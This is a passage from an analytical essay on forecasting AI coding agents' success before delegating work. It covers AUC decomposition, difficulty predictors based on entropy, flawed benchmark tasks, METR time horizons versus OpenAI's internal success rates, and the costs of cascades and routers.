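| Success by | Failure by | Pairs | Ranking |
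|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Weak agent | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | Correct |
| Weak agent | Strong agent | 20 × 20 = 400 | Wrong |
| Strong agent | Strong agent | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie |
| Weak agent | Weak agent | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | Tie |

Ties count half, so the AUC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000, or 0.80. But these forecasts can't help the engineer choose which tasks to delegate. The strong agent's forecast is 80% for every task, so the AUC for its runs alone is 0.50. Because 80% is just below her threshold of 81%, she gives every task to a person.

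Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUC for repeated attempts at the same problems into two parts. The same formula works for repeated runs by the same agents:

AUC = λ × (AUC within agents) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between agents).

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent. In the example, λ is 0.32, the AUC within agents is 0.50 and the AUC between agents is 0.94. With 500 equally tested agents of similar strength, λ would be about 0.002. Almost every pair would then compare runs from two different agents, but a delegator with only one agent needs pairs in which both runs come from that agent.

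### Constant difficulties on real results

Krsteski and Meyer measured this effect on 17 benchmarks, with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. The tasks include software repairs, competition mathematics, web navigation, security problems and office work. They fitted a Rasch model to the results, then replaced its task difficulties with worse estimates.

In the Rasch model, a success by agent *a* on task *t* ranks above a failure by agent *a*′ on task *t*′ if

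θ_a − θ_a′ > β_t − β_t′.

If every task has the same difficulty, the right side is zero and only the agents' abilities matter.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Pairs of tasks from one benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the results (oracle) | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% (all ties) |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | 0% (all ties) |
| Fitted difficulties, shuffled at random | 0.610 | 50% |

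The benchmark average closes 70% of the gap between chance and the oracle, although it doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The AUC stays well above chance even when the difficulties are shuffled, and therefore wrong.

The agents' contribution to an AUC depends on which agents are in the pool. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed results from 17 models on tasks in ten domains. Predicting success from the model's identity alone gave an AUC of 0.568, while using only the task's domain and the benchmark designers' difficulty level gave 0.826. Krsteski and Meyer's pool contains models from 2023 to 2026, which probably differ much more in ability.

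### Entropy as a sign of difficulty

Krsteski and Meyer standardized the task difficulties to remove the advantage of knowing a task's benchmark. They subtracted the benchmark's average from each task's difficulty and divided by the benchmark's standard deviation, so a task one standard deviation harder than average scores 1. They then tried to predict this score from information available before any agent starts.

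Their most distinctive predictor measures how uncertain a language model is while reading a plan for the task:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives descriptions of the task, the environment and the available actions, and writes out its reasoning in up to 4,000 tokens.
2. A small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, reads this text. At every position, it assigns a probability *p* to each possible next token.
3. The entropy at that position is *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens.

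The entropy is 0.17 if the reader gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, and 1.39 if it gives four tokens 25% each. Reasoning about a routine task should be fairly predictable, while reasoning about a hard task should take more unexpected turns.

A single difficult step in a long text can have little effect on the average entropy, so Krsteski and Meyer added measures of how much the entropy varies and whether it rises or falls through the text. These measures improved predictions on familiar benchmarks and did not worsen them on unfamiliar ones. The full predictor also uses four more reader models, the differences between the readers, embeddings of the reasoning, and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the task description.

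The predictions are estimated to take about 40,000 tokens per task, compared with about 100,000 for one run. Predicting therefore uses 25 times fewer tokens for a benchmark designer who would otherwise need ten runs per task, but only 2.5 times fewer for a delegator who would let the agent try once, although small, cheap models process many of the prediction tokens.

### How often the ranking is right

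Krsteski and Meyer tested the predictions on familiar benchmarks, where the predictor had learned from other tasks in the same benchmark, and on unseen benchmarks, which they held out entirely. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty.

| Information used | Familiar benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
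| Entropy from one reader | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy was the best single kind of information, but most of the result on familiar benchmarks came from combining it with the rest.

These correlations are easier to interpret as how often the predictor correctly ranks two tasks by their difficulty for agents. In a separate run with slightly higher correlations (0.45 and 0.28), the combined predictor did this for 68% of pairs from the same benchmark when the benchmark was familiar and 60% when it was unseen. Guessing would get 50%, and ranking tasks by length would get about 53% if difficulties follow a bell curve.

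Results also varied widely across the unseen benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so on a benchmark one standard deviation below the average, the ranking was no better than chance.

More flexible methods did not fix this. A random forest had the highest rank correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) but the lowest on unseen ones (0.130), where plain linear regression did best (0.295). Adding reader models also helped on familiar benchmarks, but not consistently on unseen ones. Like the text-based predictors described earlier, these methods probably pick up quirks of particular benchmarks.

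The advantage of entropy over embeddings is also uncertain. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection of 30 benchmarks and predicted standardized difficulty from embeddings of the task instructions. Its rank correlation on familiar benchmarks was 0.263, much higher than the 0.107 for embeddings of Claude's reasoning. The two studies used different tasks, but embeddings of the original instructions may predict difficulty better than embeddings of another model's reasoning about them.

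*Messier* also shows that rank correlation can mislead in the same way as AUC. With unstandardized difficulties, the instruction embeddings reached a rank correlation of 0.484, but the benchmark average alone reached 0.465.

Human working time may be more informative than any of these text features when the work is new. Krsteski and Meyer used a straight line to convert fitted difficulty into human time on 1,676 tasks with recorded times. On benchmarks left out of the fit, the predicted and recorded times had an average rank correlation of 0.46. Because a straight line keeps tasks in the same order, difficulty and human time are correlated about this closely within a benchmark. This is about twice the correlation for the combined text features on unseen benchmarks. However, it comes from fewer tasks, and a delegator's estimate of the time would be less accurate than a recorded one.

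### Broken tasks and remembered answers

Krsteski and Meyer also calculated a residual for each task, which is the observed standardized difficulty minus the predicted one. A large positive residual means agents found the task much harder than its description suggested, perhaps because the task is broken, while a large negative one means they found it much easier, perhaps because the models saw the solution in training.

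They illustrated this with two repairs to Django, a web framework, from SWE-bench Verified.

| | Agents' success rate | Observed difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-14725 | 9% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| django-11451 | 72% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

Both tasks appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tests for the first require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not mention. For the second, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix from memory after seeing a short hint.

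The signs of the residuals match these explanations, but two cases are weak evidence, especially these two. The predictor gave both tasks the same difficulty, so the residuals differ only because the agents' results differ. A list of the hardest and easiest tasks would have separated them just as well. The second residual is also not unusual, because with predictions this inaccurate, roughly a quarter of all tasks would have a residual of −0.56 or lower.

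The same task can have both problems. OpenAI also cites django-14725 as evidence of memorization, because GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that version 4.1 introduced `edit_only`. An agent would probably fail the task without that memory but could pass with it, and a single difficulty number averages over both kinds of agent. A negative residual can also come from weak tests that let an incomplete fix pass.

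Broken tasks are common enough to affect the difficulty scores. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Krsteski and Meyer's 17 benchmarks include both of these, so some of the difficulty that their predictor is meant to forecast comes from faulty grading, which a task description may not reveal.

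An engineer can use residuals more simply. If an agent repeatedly fails a job that looked easy, she should check whether her instructions leave out something her tests require.

### What the AUC results are worth for one agent

The criticism does not overturn the results for coding agents. Ge and colleagues used each agent's average success rate as the baseline, which is equivalent to giving every task the same difficulty. Using predicted difficulties instead raised the AUC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.718 to 0.841. Both forecasts use the same information about the agents, so the improvement must come from information about the tasks.

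A rough calculation can remove the effect of differences between agents. It assumes that abilities and difficulties follow bell curves, and it considers a single agent that succeeds half the time. For that agent, forecasts based only on the task statement and the code, which the engineer would have, would reach an AUC of about 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.70 on Terminal-Bench and 0.68 on SWE-bench Pro. On GSO, where these forecasts did slightly worse than the baseline, they would do little or no better than chance.

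Direct measurements for a single agent are similar or somewhat lower. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used 67,074 runs by one agent on 6,306 software tasks. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty would score 0.50. A simple predictor that used the words in the problem report and the codebase's name reached 0.616. The best version of EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure, reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything.

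Zhou and colleagues also measured AUC for one model at a time, but each AUC covers questions from many benchmarks, so differences between benchmarks can still inflate it. Their word-embedding predictor fell to chance on new benchmarks, so it probably did little more than identify which benchmark a question came from. The demand ratings predicted success much better on new benchmarks. Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, so routers have the same weakness as the pooled forecasts.

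A forecast can also reach a high AUC using only information about the task, not the particular run. Bulut found that an estimate of each problem's difficulty predicted with an AUC of 0.873 whether DeepSeek-R1's answers were correct, without using the answers. A probe of a model's activations after the first four tokens of its answer reached 0.849 over all problems, but only 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Being unable to distinguish between such attempts is a serious flaw in a system meant to stop failing runs, but not in a forecast made before the run starts.

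Models' forecasts of their own success compare better with difficulty-based predictions once the agents' contribution is removed from those predictions. On SWE-bench Pro, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.64 when forecasting their own success. It is fairer to compare these with the AUC of about 0.68 for predicted difficulty alone than with the published 0.735. The models' forecasts were tested on only 100 tasks, so the remaining gap between predicted difficulty and the better two models could be due to chance.

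## Whether forecasts built on benchmarks hold for real work

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from benchmarks, where someone prepared each task, defined success and usually wrote a program to check for it. Nobody has done this for the engineer's authentication fault. Forecasts built on one benchmark lose accuracy on another, and her work may differ from all of them.

One side of this dispute thinks benchmark forecasts hold for real work once they are corrected. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR expected every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same field, but did not know how large the gap was or whether it was a constant factor. A delegator can measure the gap once and divide later forecasts by it as long as it stays constant while models improve. Otherwise, an old correction will mislead her.

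Critics think benchmark horizons are of little use for real work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict them. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success.

### Work outside software

METR compared domains using public scores from nine benchmarks. For some benchmarks, only a model's overall score was available, so METR assumed that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, as on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. On this assumption, an agent that passes 30% of a set of four-minute tasks has a 50% horizon of about a minute and a half.

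Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs. Inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of the failures on one of the two computer-use benchmarks. But agents also did badly on the other, where they could read the page's underlying structure as text, so inaccurate clicking probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

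A gap this large can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, with GPT-5's slope in both. Its chance of success on a ten-minute job is 87% if the job is programming and 21% if it is navigating an unfamiliar website. The engineer, who needs at least an 81% chance of success, should delegate the programming job and keep the website job.

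These scores date from early 2025, and agents have become much better at using computers since then. The ratio may have stayed accurate for longer, because horizons in the two domains were growing at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months, so no fixed ratio could convert a software horizon into a driving one.

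### When longer work is not harder

A correction of this kind also assumes that longer tasks are harder, which is not always true. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its 50% horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes of video.

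To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which the benchmark records how much of the video is relevant. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the model's success rate by 0.9 percentage points (95% interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3). METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, since the question stays about the same length.

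The result for SWE-Lancer is more worrying for a software team. This benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs and the prices clients paid for them. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, but it did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. The jobs seem to need much the same skills as other software benchmarks on which task length does predict success. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the reason for the difference was still unknown.

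Price may be a poor measure of time, because it also depends on urgency and the client's budget. In that case the result is little evidence for or against forecasts based on hours, but it still means the engineer should not use a contractor's quote to measure difficulty.

METR left benchmarks out of its main comparison if the time humans need for a task was too weakly related to success for most models. Its time horizons for other domains therefore describe fields where task length predicts success at least moderately well. Before using task length to forecast success on a new kind of work, a delegator should check whether the agent fails at her longer jobs more often than her shorter ones.

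### Whose hours count

Even within software, the same job takes different people very different amounts of time. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Like a contractor, an agent starts without the maintainers' knowledge of the project.

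Suppose the authentication fault would take the engineer ten minutes because she wrote the service. A contractor might need between 50 minutes and three hours. GPT-5's curve gives an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task, but only 69% on a 50-minute task and 44% on a three-hour task. If she bases the forecast on her own time, she delegates a job that she should have kept.

Her familiarity with the code also makes her cheaper. In the worked example, a person costs 40. If she needs only a fifth of the time at the same hourly rate, she costs 8, less than the 10 it costs to run the agent and check its work. Delegating then never saves money, however reliable the agent is, unless her time is scarce enough to be worth more than her hourly rate.

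Estimating a newcomer's time avoids this error, but the 5-to-18 range comes from a few issues in one organization's code. A newcomer may need hardly any extra time for a self-contained script, but much more for a system whose design only the maintainers know.

### Messy tasks

Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that could make real work harder than their tests, such as whether mistakes are irreversible, whether the environment changes while the agent works, and whether there is a way to check the result. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Their success improved over time at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which supports the idea of correcting benchmark-based forecasts to fit real work.

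However, even the messier tasks were fairly clean. The average task had about 3 of the 16 features of messiness and none had more than 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. A correction fitted to these tasks would have to be extrapolated well beyond them to cover such work. METR's later tests of judgment, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, suggest that this would be unreliable.

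Training adds another source of error, because models practise on tasks that a program can grade. Kwa notes that to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than those AI companies use in training, which is hard. METR also mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in one or two years, which could bias the results.

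### What a horizon allows someone to delegate

Kwa warns in the note that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. One reason is that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to notice. In the engineer's formula, the threshold reaches 98% if a failure costs 1,400 instead of 60.

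Even if a model had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, as estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra, and its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, it would succeed 98% of the time only on tasks of up to about 20 minutes. That limit is a guess, because METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high. So Marcus is right that data are missing, though this matters less to an engineer whose threshold is 81%.

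Kwa argues that doubling an agent's horizon does not double the share of work it can take over. The agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out. If ten six-minute interventions become five 12-minute ones, a person still spends an hour helping.

To predict how much time delegation saves, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves. Kwa suggests measuring this from coding-tool logs or screen recordings. METR's tasks cannot provide this data because they involve no back-and-forth with a person. They are also self-contained, while most jobs that take months require collaboration.

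### Success rates inside OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports how coding agents performed on work that OpenAI's own researchers gave them. An AI agent classified whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the trend chart also omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

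OpenAI published a second set of results using an updated method on 18 November. The table shows how often agents succeeded without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column applies METR's formula to the middle of each range, with a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra |
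|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 90% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 83% |

A delegator who trusted the formula would give both groups of tasks to the agent. Using the engineer's costs, she would expect a 2–4 hour task to be worth 74 on average if the agent did it, compared with 60 if a person did. At a success rate of 46%, giving the task to the agent would be worth only about 4.

The comparison exaggerates the gap if researchers sometimes step in when the agent would have succeeded alone, perhaps to save time or because they have a better idea. Without help, agents completed 25% of the tasks that involve writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counts the other 75% as failures, but agents may have completed some of those with help. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks from the previous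 six months had needed at least one intervention.

This difference between working alone and working with help also explains how OpenAI could say in September that it had an automated "research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An engineer who expects to answer the agent's questions should want a forecast of its success with help and an estimate of how much help it will need. If she plans to leave the agent running overnight, its success rate without help is the better guide.

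The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% of tasks that involved code for running and serving models. The odds of success differ by a factor of 11. If the odds fall with task length at the rate implied by OpenAI's October results, a task would have to be about 39 times longer to lower them that much. Some of the difference may be due to length, since the two kinds of task may not take equally long, but a single correction for all of a company's work would be wrong for both.

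### A gap of 30 or 40 times

Naam compares benchmark-based figures with companies' internal figures for an agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The benchmark-based figures are extrapolations that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR horizon. Naam finds that the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the internal one for OpenAI's model and 41 times for Google's.

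Naam also compares the internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September, which gives larger ratios of 133 and 177. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of the first figure. If each October rate is placed at the middle of its range, METR's formula matches the rates with a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and a slope of 0.66. The 80% horizon is then about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. This is an extrapolation, because the published rates start at two hours, but it suggests that Naam has not misread OpenAI's data.

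The benchmark estimates are less certain. If GPT-6 Astra has a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope, its 80% horizon is 7.3 hours, or 27 times the 16 minutes. This roughly agrees with Naam's ratio of 33. The 26.7-hour estimate is much higher, so the ratios of 133 and 177 probably overstate the gap.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of the models in Naam's comparison, also suggests that the company's agents still need a good deal of help. It finds that agents are automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but it finds no significant acceleration of the work as a whole.

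### How much of the gap is real

Naam responds to three objections: ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some real tasks are impossible. Nobody outside Anthropic can test whether it is far ahead, because it has not published comparable data. The objection about impossible tasks can be tested roughly. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong.

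If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. The next table shows the October horizons recalculated for possible tasks only, assuming that some share of the tasks in both groups was impossible, and compares them with the benchmark figure of 7.3 hours.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Benchmark 80% horizon is longer by |
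|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 27 times |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 17 times |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 10 times |
| 50% | 8.2 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.6 times |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the ratio, but they would nearly close the gap only if about half of the tasks were impossible. That share seems too high for work that professional researchers chose to delegate.

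METR and OpenAI may have counted different people's hours, which could explain more of the ratio of 27. METR's times are for skilled people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates instead reflect how long its own researchers would need in code they know, a contractor might take 5 to 18 times as long on the same tasks. The ratio would then shrink to between 1.5 and 5. This effect is larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler estimated for differences between the people METR timed.

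So much of the dispute may be about units. But a manager usually measures a task by the hours her own team would need, so the gap is real for her whatever its cause.

### Whether one correction is enough

Judging by OpenAI's two sets of monthly rates, a correction made in March would no longer have worked in October. The formula fitted to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes, so this horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Over the same period, the benchmark trend METR measured, a doubling every 3.6 months, would have multiplied both horizons by 3.9.

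A team that calculated its own correction in March and then followed the benchmark trend would have overestimated its October 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5 and its October 80% horizon by a factor of 3. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so these rates do not measure the models' progress alone. If people delegate harder work as agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. A researcher measuring AI progress would need to remove that effect, but the engineer has to forecast success on the work her team delegates now. She should therefore use recent outcomes from that work to correct benchmark forecasts for each kind of task separately.

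## Whether to forecast or to let the agent try

The most relevant outcome is the agent's own result on the task. The engineer can get it by letting the agent attempt the repair and checking the patch. If the patch fails, she can pass the job to a stronger model or a person. She needs no benchmark, past records or access to the model's activations.

A single graded attempt can reveal a lot about whether an agent will succeed on the same task again. Suppose an agent always solves a third of a team's tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Its chance of success on a random task is 50%. On six tasks, two of each kind, it should succeed on three on average, the two it always solves and one of the mixed ones. If it tries those three again, it should succeed on 2.5 on average. So after one success, its chance of another on the same task is 83%, and after one failure,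 its chance of success is 17%. Used to forecast the next run, the first result has an AUC of 0.83, compared with about 0.7 for forecasting one agent's success from the task statement and the code.

Real runs can agree even more closely. In the results for GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a second run succeeds 99% of the time if the first succeeded and 6% of the time if it failed. For the much weaker coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the figures are about 73% and 7%.

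If a check catches every failure, the engineer should let the agent try whenever its chance of success is above 25%. In the illustration, that chance is 50% at first and 17% after one failure, so she should let the agent try once and hand the task to a person if it fails. This yields an average of 70 per task (90 when the agent succeeds and 50 when a person has to take over), compared with 60 for giving every task to a person. Knowing the agent's success rate on every task in advance would raise the average only to 73, by letting her skip the attempts that are certain to fail. Forecasting adds little when attempts are harmless and checks are reliable and take little effort.

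### How a cascade works

A cascade applies the same idea to models with different prices. A cheap model attempts the task, a check accepts or rejects the result, and a rejected task goes to a more expensive model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes two early systems, FrugalGPT, which uses a separate scoring model as the check, and AutoMix, which has the cheap model review its own answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses the simplest check, which accepts an answer if the model gave it a high enough probability.

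If the cheap model costs *c*₁, the check costs *k*, the expensive model costs *c*₂ and the check accepts a share *s* of the results, the average cost per task is

*c*₁ + *k* + (1 − *s*)*c*₂.

Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) point out in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that a cascade can cost more than going straight to the expensive model. With the check included, a cascade saves money only if *s* is greater than (*c*₁ + *k*)/*c*₂. The engineer's 25% comes from the same rule, since an attempt and its check cost 10 and the second stage, a person, costs 40.

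Suppose a team has 100 tasks. A cheap model costs 1 per task and solves 60 of them. A strong model costs 10 per task and solves the same 60 plus 20 more, leaving 20 that neither can solve. A router predicts whether the cheap model will succeed, and is right for 75% of the tasks that model can solve and 75% of those it can't. It therefore sends 55 tasks to the cheap model and 45 to the strong one, for a total cost of 55 + 450 = 505. A cascade runs the cheap model on every task, checks each result, and sends the failures to the strong model. If the check is perfect and costs 2 per task, the cascade costs 300 for the first stage and 400 for the 40 failures, or 700 in total.

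| | Total cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model for every task | 1,000 | 80 |
| Router | 505 | 75 |
| Cascade, free check | 500 | 80 |
| Cascade, check costs 2 | 700 | 80 |
| Cascade, check costs 5 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Cascade, check costs 2 and accepts a fifth of the failures | 620 | 76 |

With a free check, the cascade costs less than the router and solves more tasks. With a check that costs 2, the cascade solves five more tasks than the router for an extra 195, or 39 each. That is still worthwhile for the engineer, who values a success at 160 more than a failure. With a check that costs 5, the cascade is no longer cheaper than the strong model. The lax check in the last row makes the cascade look cheaper, but it accepts eight bad results, and the strong model would have solved four of those tasks.

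A team can also combine the two methods. The system in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) sends queries that look hard straight to the strong model and tries the rest on a cheap one first. In the example, using the router this way would cost 715 if each check costs 2, slightly more than the plain cascade. If each check costs 5, it would cost 880, compared with 1,000 for the plain cascade. A moderately accurate forecast is therefore more useful when attempts are expensive to check.

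### Cascades and routers on real tasks

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) compares a cascade with a router on 466 repairs from SWE-bench Verified. It calculates what each policy would have cost from recorded runs of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and a large one, GLM-4.7. The cascade gives the small model up to two hours, then starts the large model from scratch if the small one runs out of time or its patch fails the tests. The router uses a rough estimate of how long each repair would take a person, and sends those over an hour straight to the large model. The small model tries the rest first, and the router sends any it fails to the large model.

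The cascade used 16.4% less computing time than running the large model on every task, and the router used 17.9% less. Both solved 73.4% of the tasks, slightly more than the large model alone (71.2%), perhaps because some tasks got a second attempt.

The near tie is weak evidence against forecasting. The router had perfect information about how long each repair takes a person but none about the small model, which solved only 36% of the repairs that take a person between 15 minutes and an hour. Most of its attempts at those tasks therefore failed under either policy. The comparison also favours trying first because the benchmark already had tests to check every patch, whereas an engineer with a new fault has none unless someone writes them.

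Which method works better can depend on how well answers can be checked. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, scored both methods by average quality over a range of budgets. On software repairs with perfect tests, their cascade scored 53.2% and their router 40.5%, no better than mixing models without looking at the task. On a blend of mathematics and programming questions, the router scored 58.2% and the cascade 48.7%. For these questions, the router could use the benchmark each one came from to pick a specialist model, while the cascade had no good way to check the answers.

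Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that a cascade is worthwhile only if quality can be estimated much better after an attempt than before it. An agent's own opinion of its patch does not meet this condition, since the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were no better at judging their finished patches than at predicting beforehand whether they would succeed. A delegator who wants to let the agent try first therefore needs tests or a competent reviewer.

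### When a likely failure is worth escalating

A check or forecast may correctly show that the cheap model will fail, but passing the task to another model helps only if that model succeeds. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) examined 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 994 failures, 45% were on 64 tasks that none of the models solved.

Even so, a second attempt helped much more than a better first choice. Giving every task the best model failed to one fixed alternative model raised the success rate by 6.9 percentage points, assuming a perfect check for failure. A router that chose one model for each task in advance raised it by 0.4 points (95% interval −1.8 to 2.9).

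The second attempt can come from the same model. If model A succeeds 70% of the time on every task and model B 60%, and all runs are independent, trying both solves 88% of tasks, but trying A twice solves 91%. In practice, the value of a retry depends on how much an agent's results vary between runs on the same task. For two older Llama models that Shi and Assunção studied, this variation accounted for 42% of all variation in outcomes, so a retry had a real chance of working. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on the computer-use tasks, a retry would help much less there.

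Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much a confidence score helps in choosing which tasks to pass on. Compared with passing on the same number at random, and averaged over all possible numbers, the gain in accuracy from a two-model cascade is

π₁(1 − π₁)(AUC₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(AUC₂ − ½).

Here π₁ and π₂ are the shares of tasks that the first and second models get right, and AUC₁ and AUC₂ measure how well the score predicts each model's success. Suppose the models get 60% and 80% right, and the score predicts the first model's success with an AUC of 0.85. If the score is unrelated to the second model's success, the gain is 8.4 points. If the score mainly reflects how hard a task is for both models, and predicts the second model's success with an AUC of 0.80, the gain is 3.6 points.

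In practice, a small model's confidence scores often don't distinguish tasks that only the small model fails from tasks that the larger model fails too. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that the small model is equally uncertain about both. In Bouchard's tests on five benchmarks, two-model cascades were still 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons.

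### Choosing among more expensive methods

An engineer can also escalate by having the same model use a more expensive method. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, once with each of four methods. The table gives the results on 423 held-out problems.

| | Average tokens | Problems solved |
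|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 18,200 | 56.3% |
| Repeated self-correction | 47,600 | 78.5% |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 401,900 | 84.9% |
| Group deliberation | 622,100 | 88.9% |

After each direct attempt on the full set, the researchers asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct. These estimates predicted failure with an AUC of 0.88. They also predicted, with an AUC of 0.85, whether any of the methods that use more compute would solve a problem the direct attempt got wrong.

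They were much less useful for choosing a method. For 8.8% of the problems, the planner team was the cheapest method that worked. When problems were flagged starting from the least confident answer, only about 17% of those flagged were of this kind, averaged over possible cut-offs. For problems that only group deliberation solved, the figure was 10%, compared with 4.2% for random selection. Some of these labels also reflect luck, because each method ran only once per problem.

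Yang and colleagues also tested a real forecast by having the model state its confidence before its direct attempt. If its confidence was at least 70%, it made one direct attempt, and otherwise it used self-correction. This rule solved 78.0% of the problems with 45,000 tokens on average, while using gpt-oss-120b as a router among all four methods solved 73.8% with 71,300. But self-correcting on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the forecast reduced token use by only about 5%. The model's estimates were also much less informative outside mathematics. On two sets of biology questions, its confidence after answering predicted failure with AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.61.

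### When trying first goes wrong

Most of these comparisons leave out the harm a failed attempt can do. If an agent edits a separate copy of the authentication code, it can do little damage, because the engineer can throw the patch away. But if it changes the live user database or emails every customer, it may do harm that she can't undo, even if she notices the failure at once.

Write *D* for the damage from a failed attempt that the check catches. With the earlier symbols, where *a* is the cost of running and checking the agent and *h* the cost of a person, trying first pays if

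*p* > (*a* + *D*)/(*h* + *D*).

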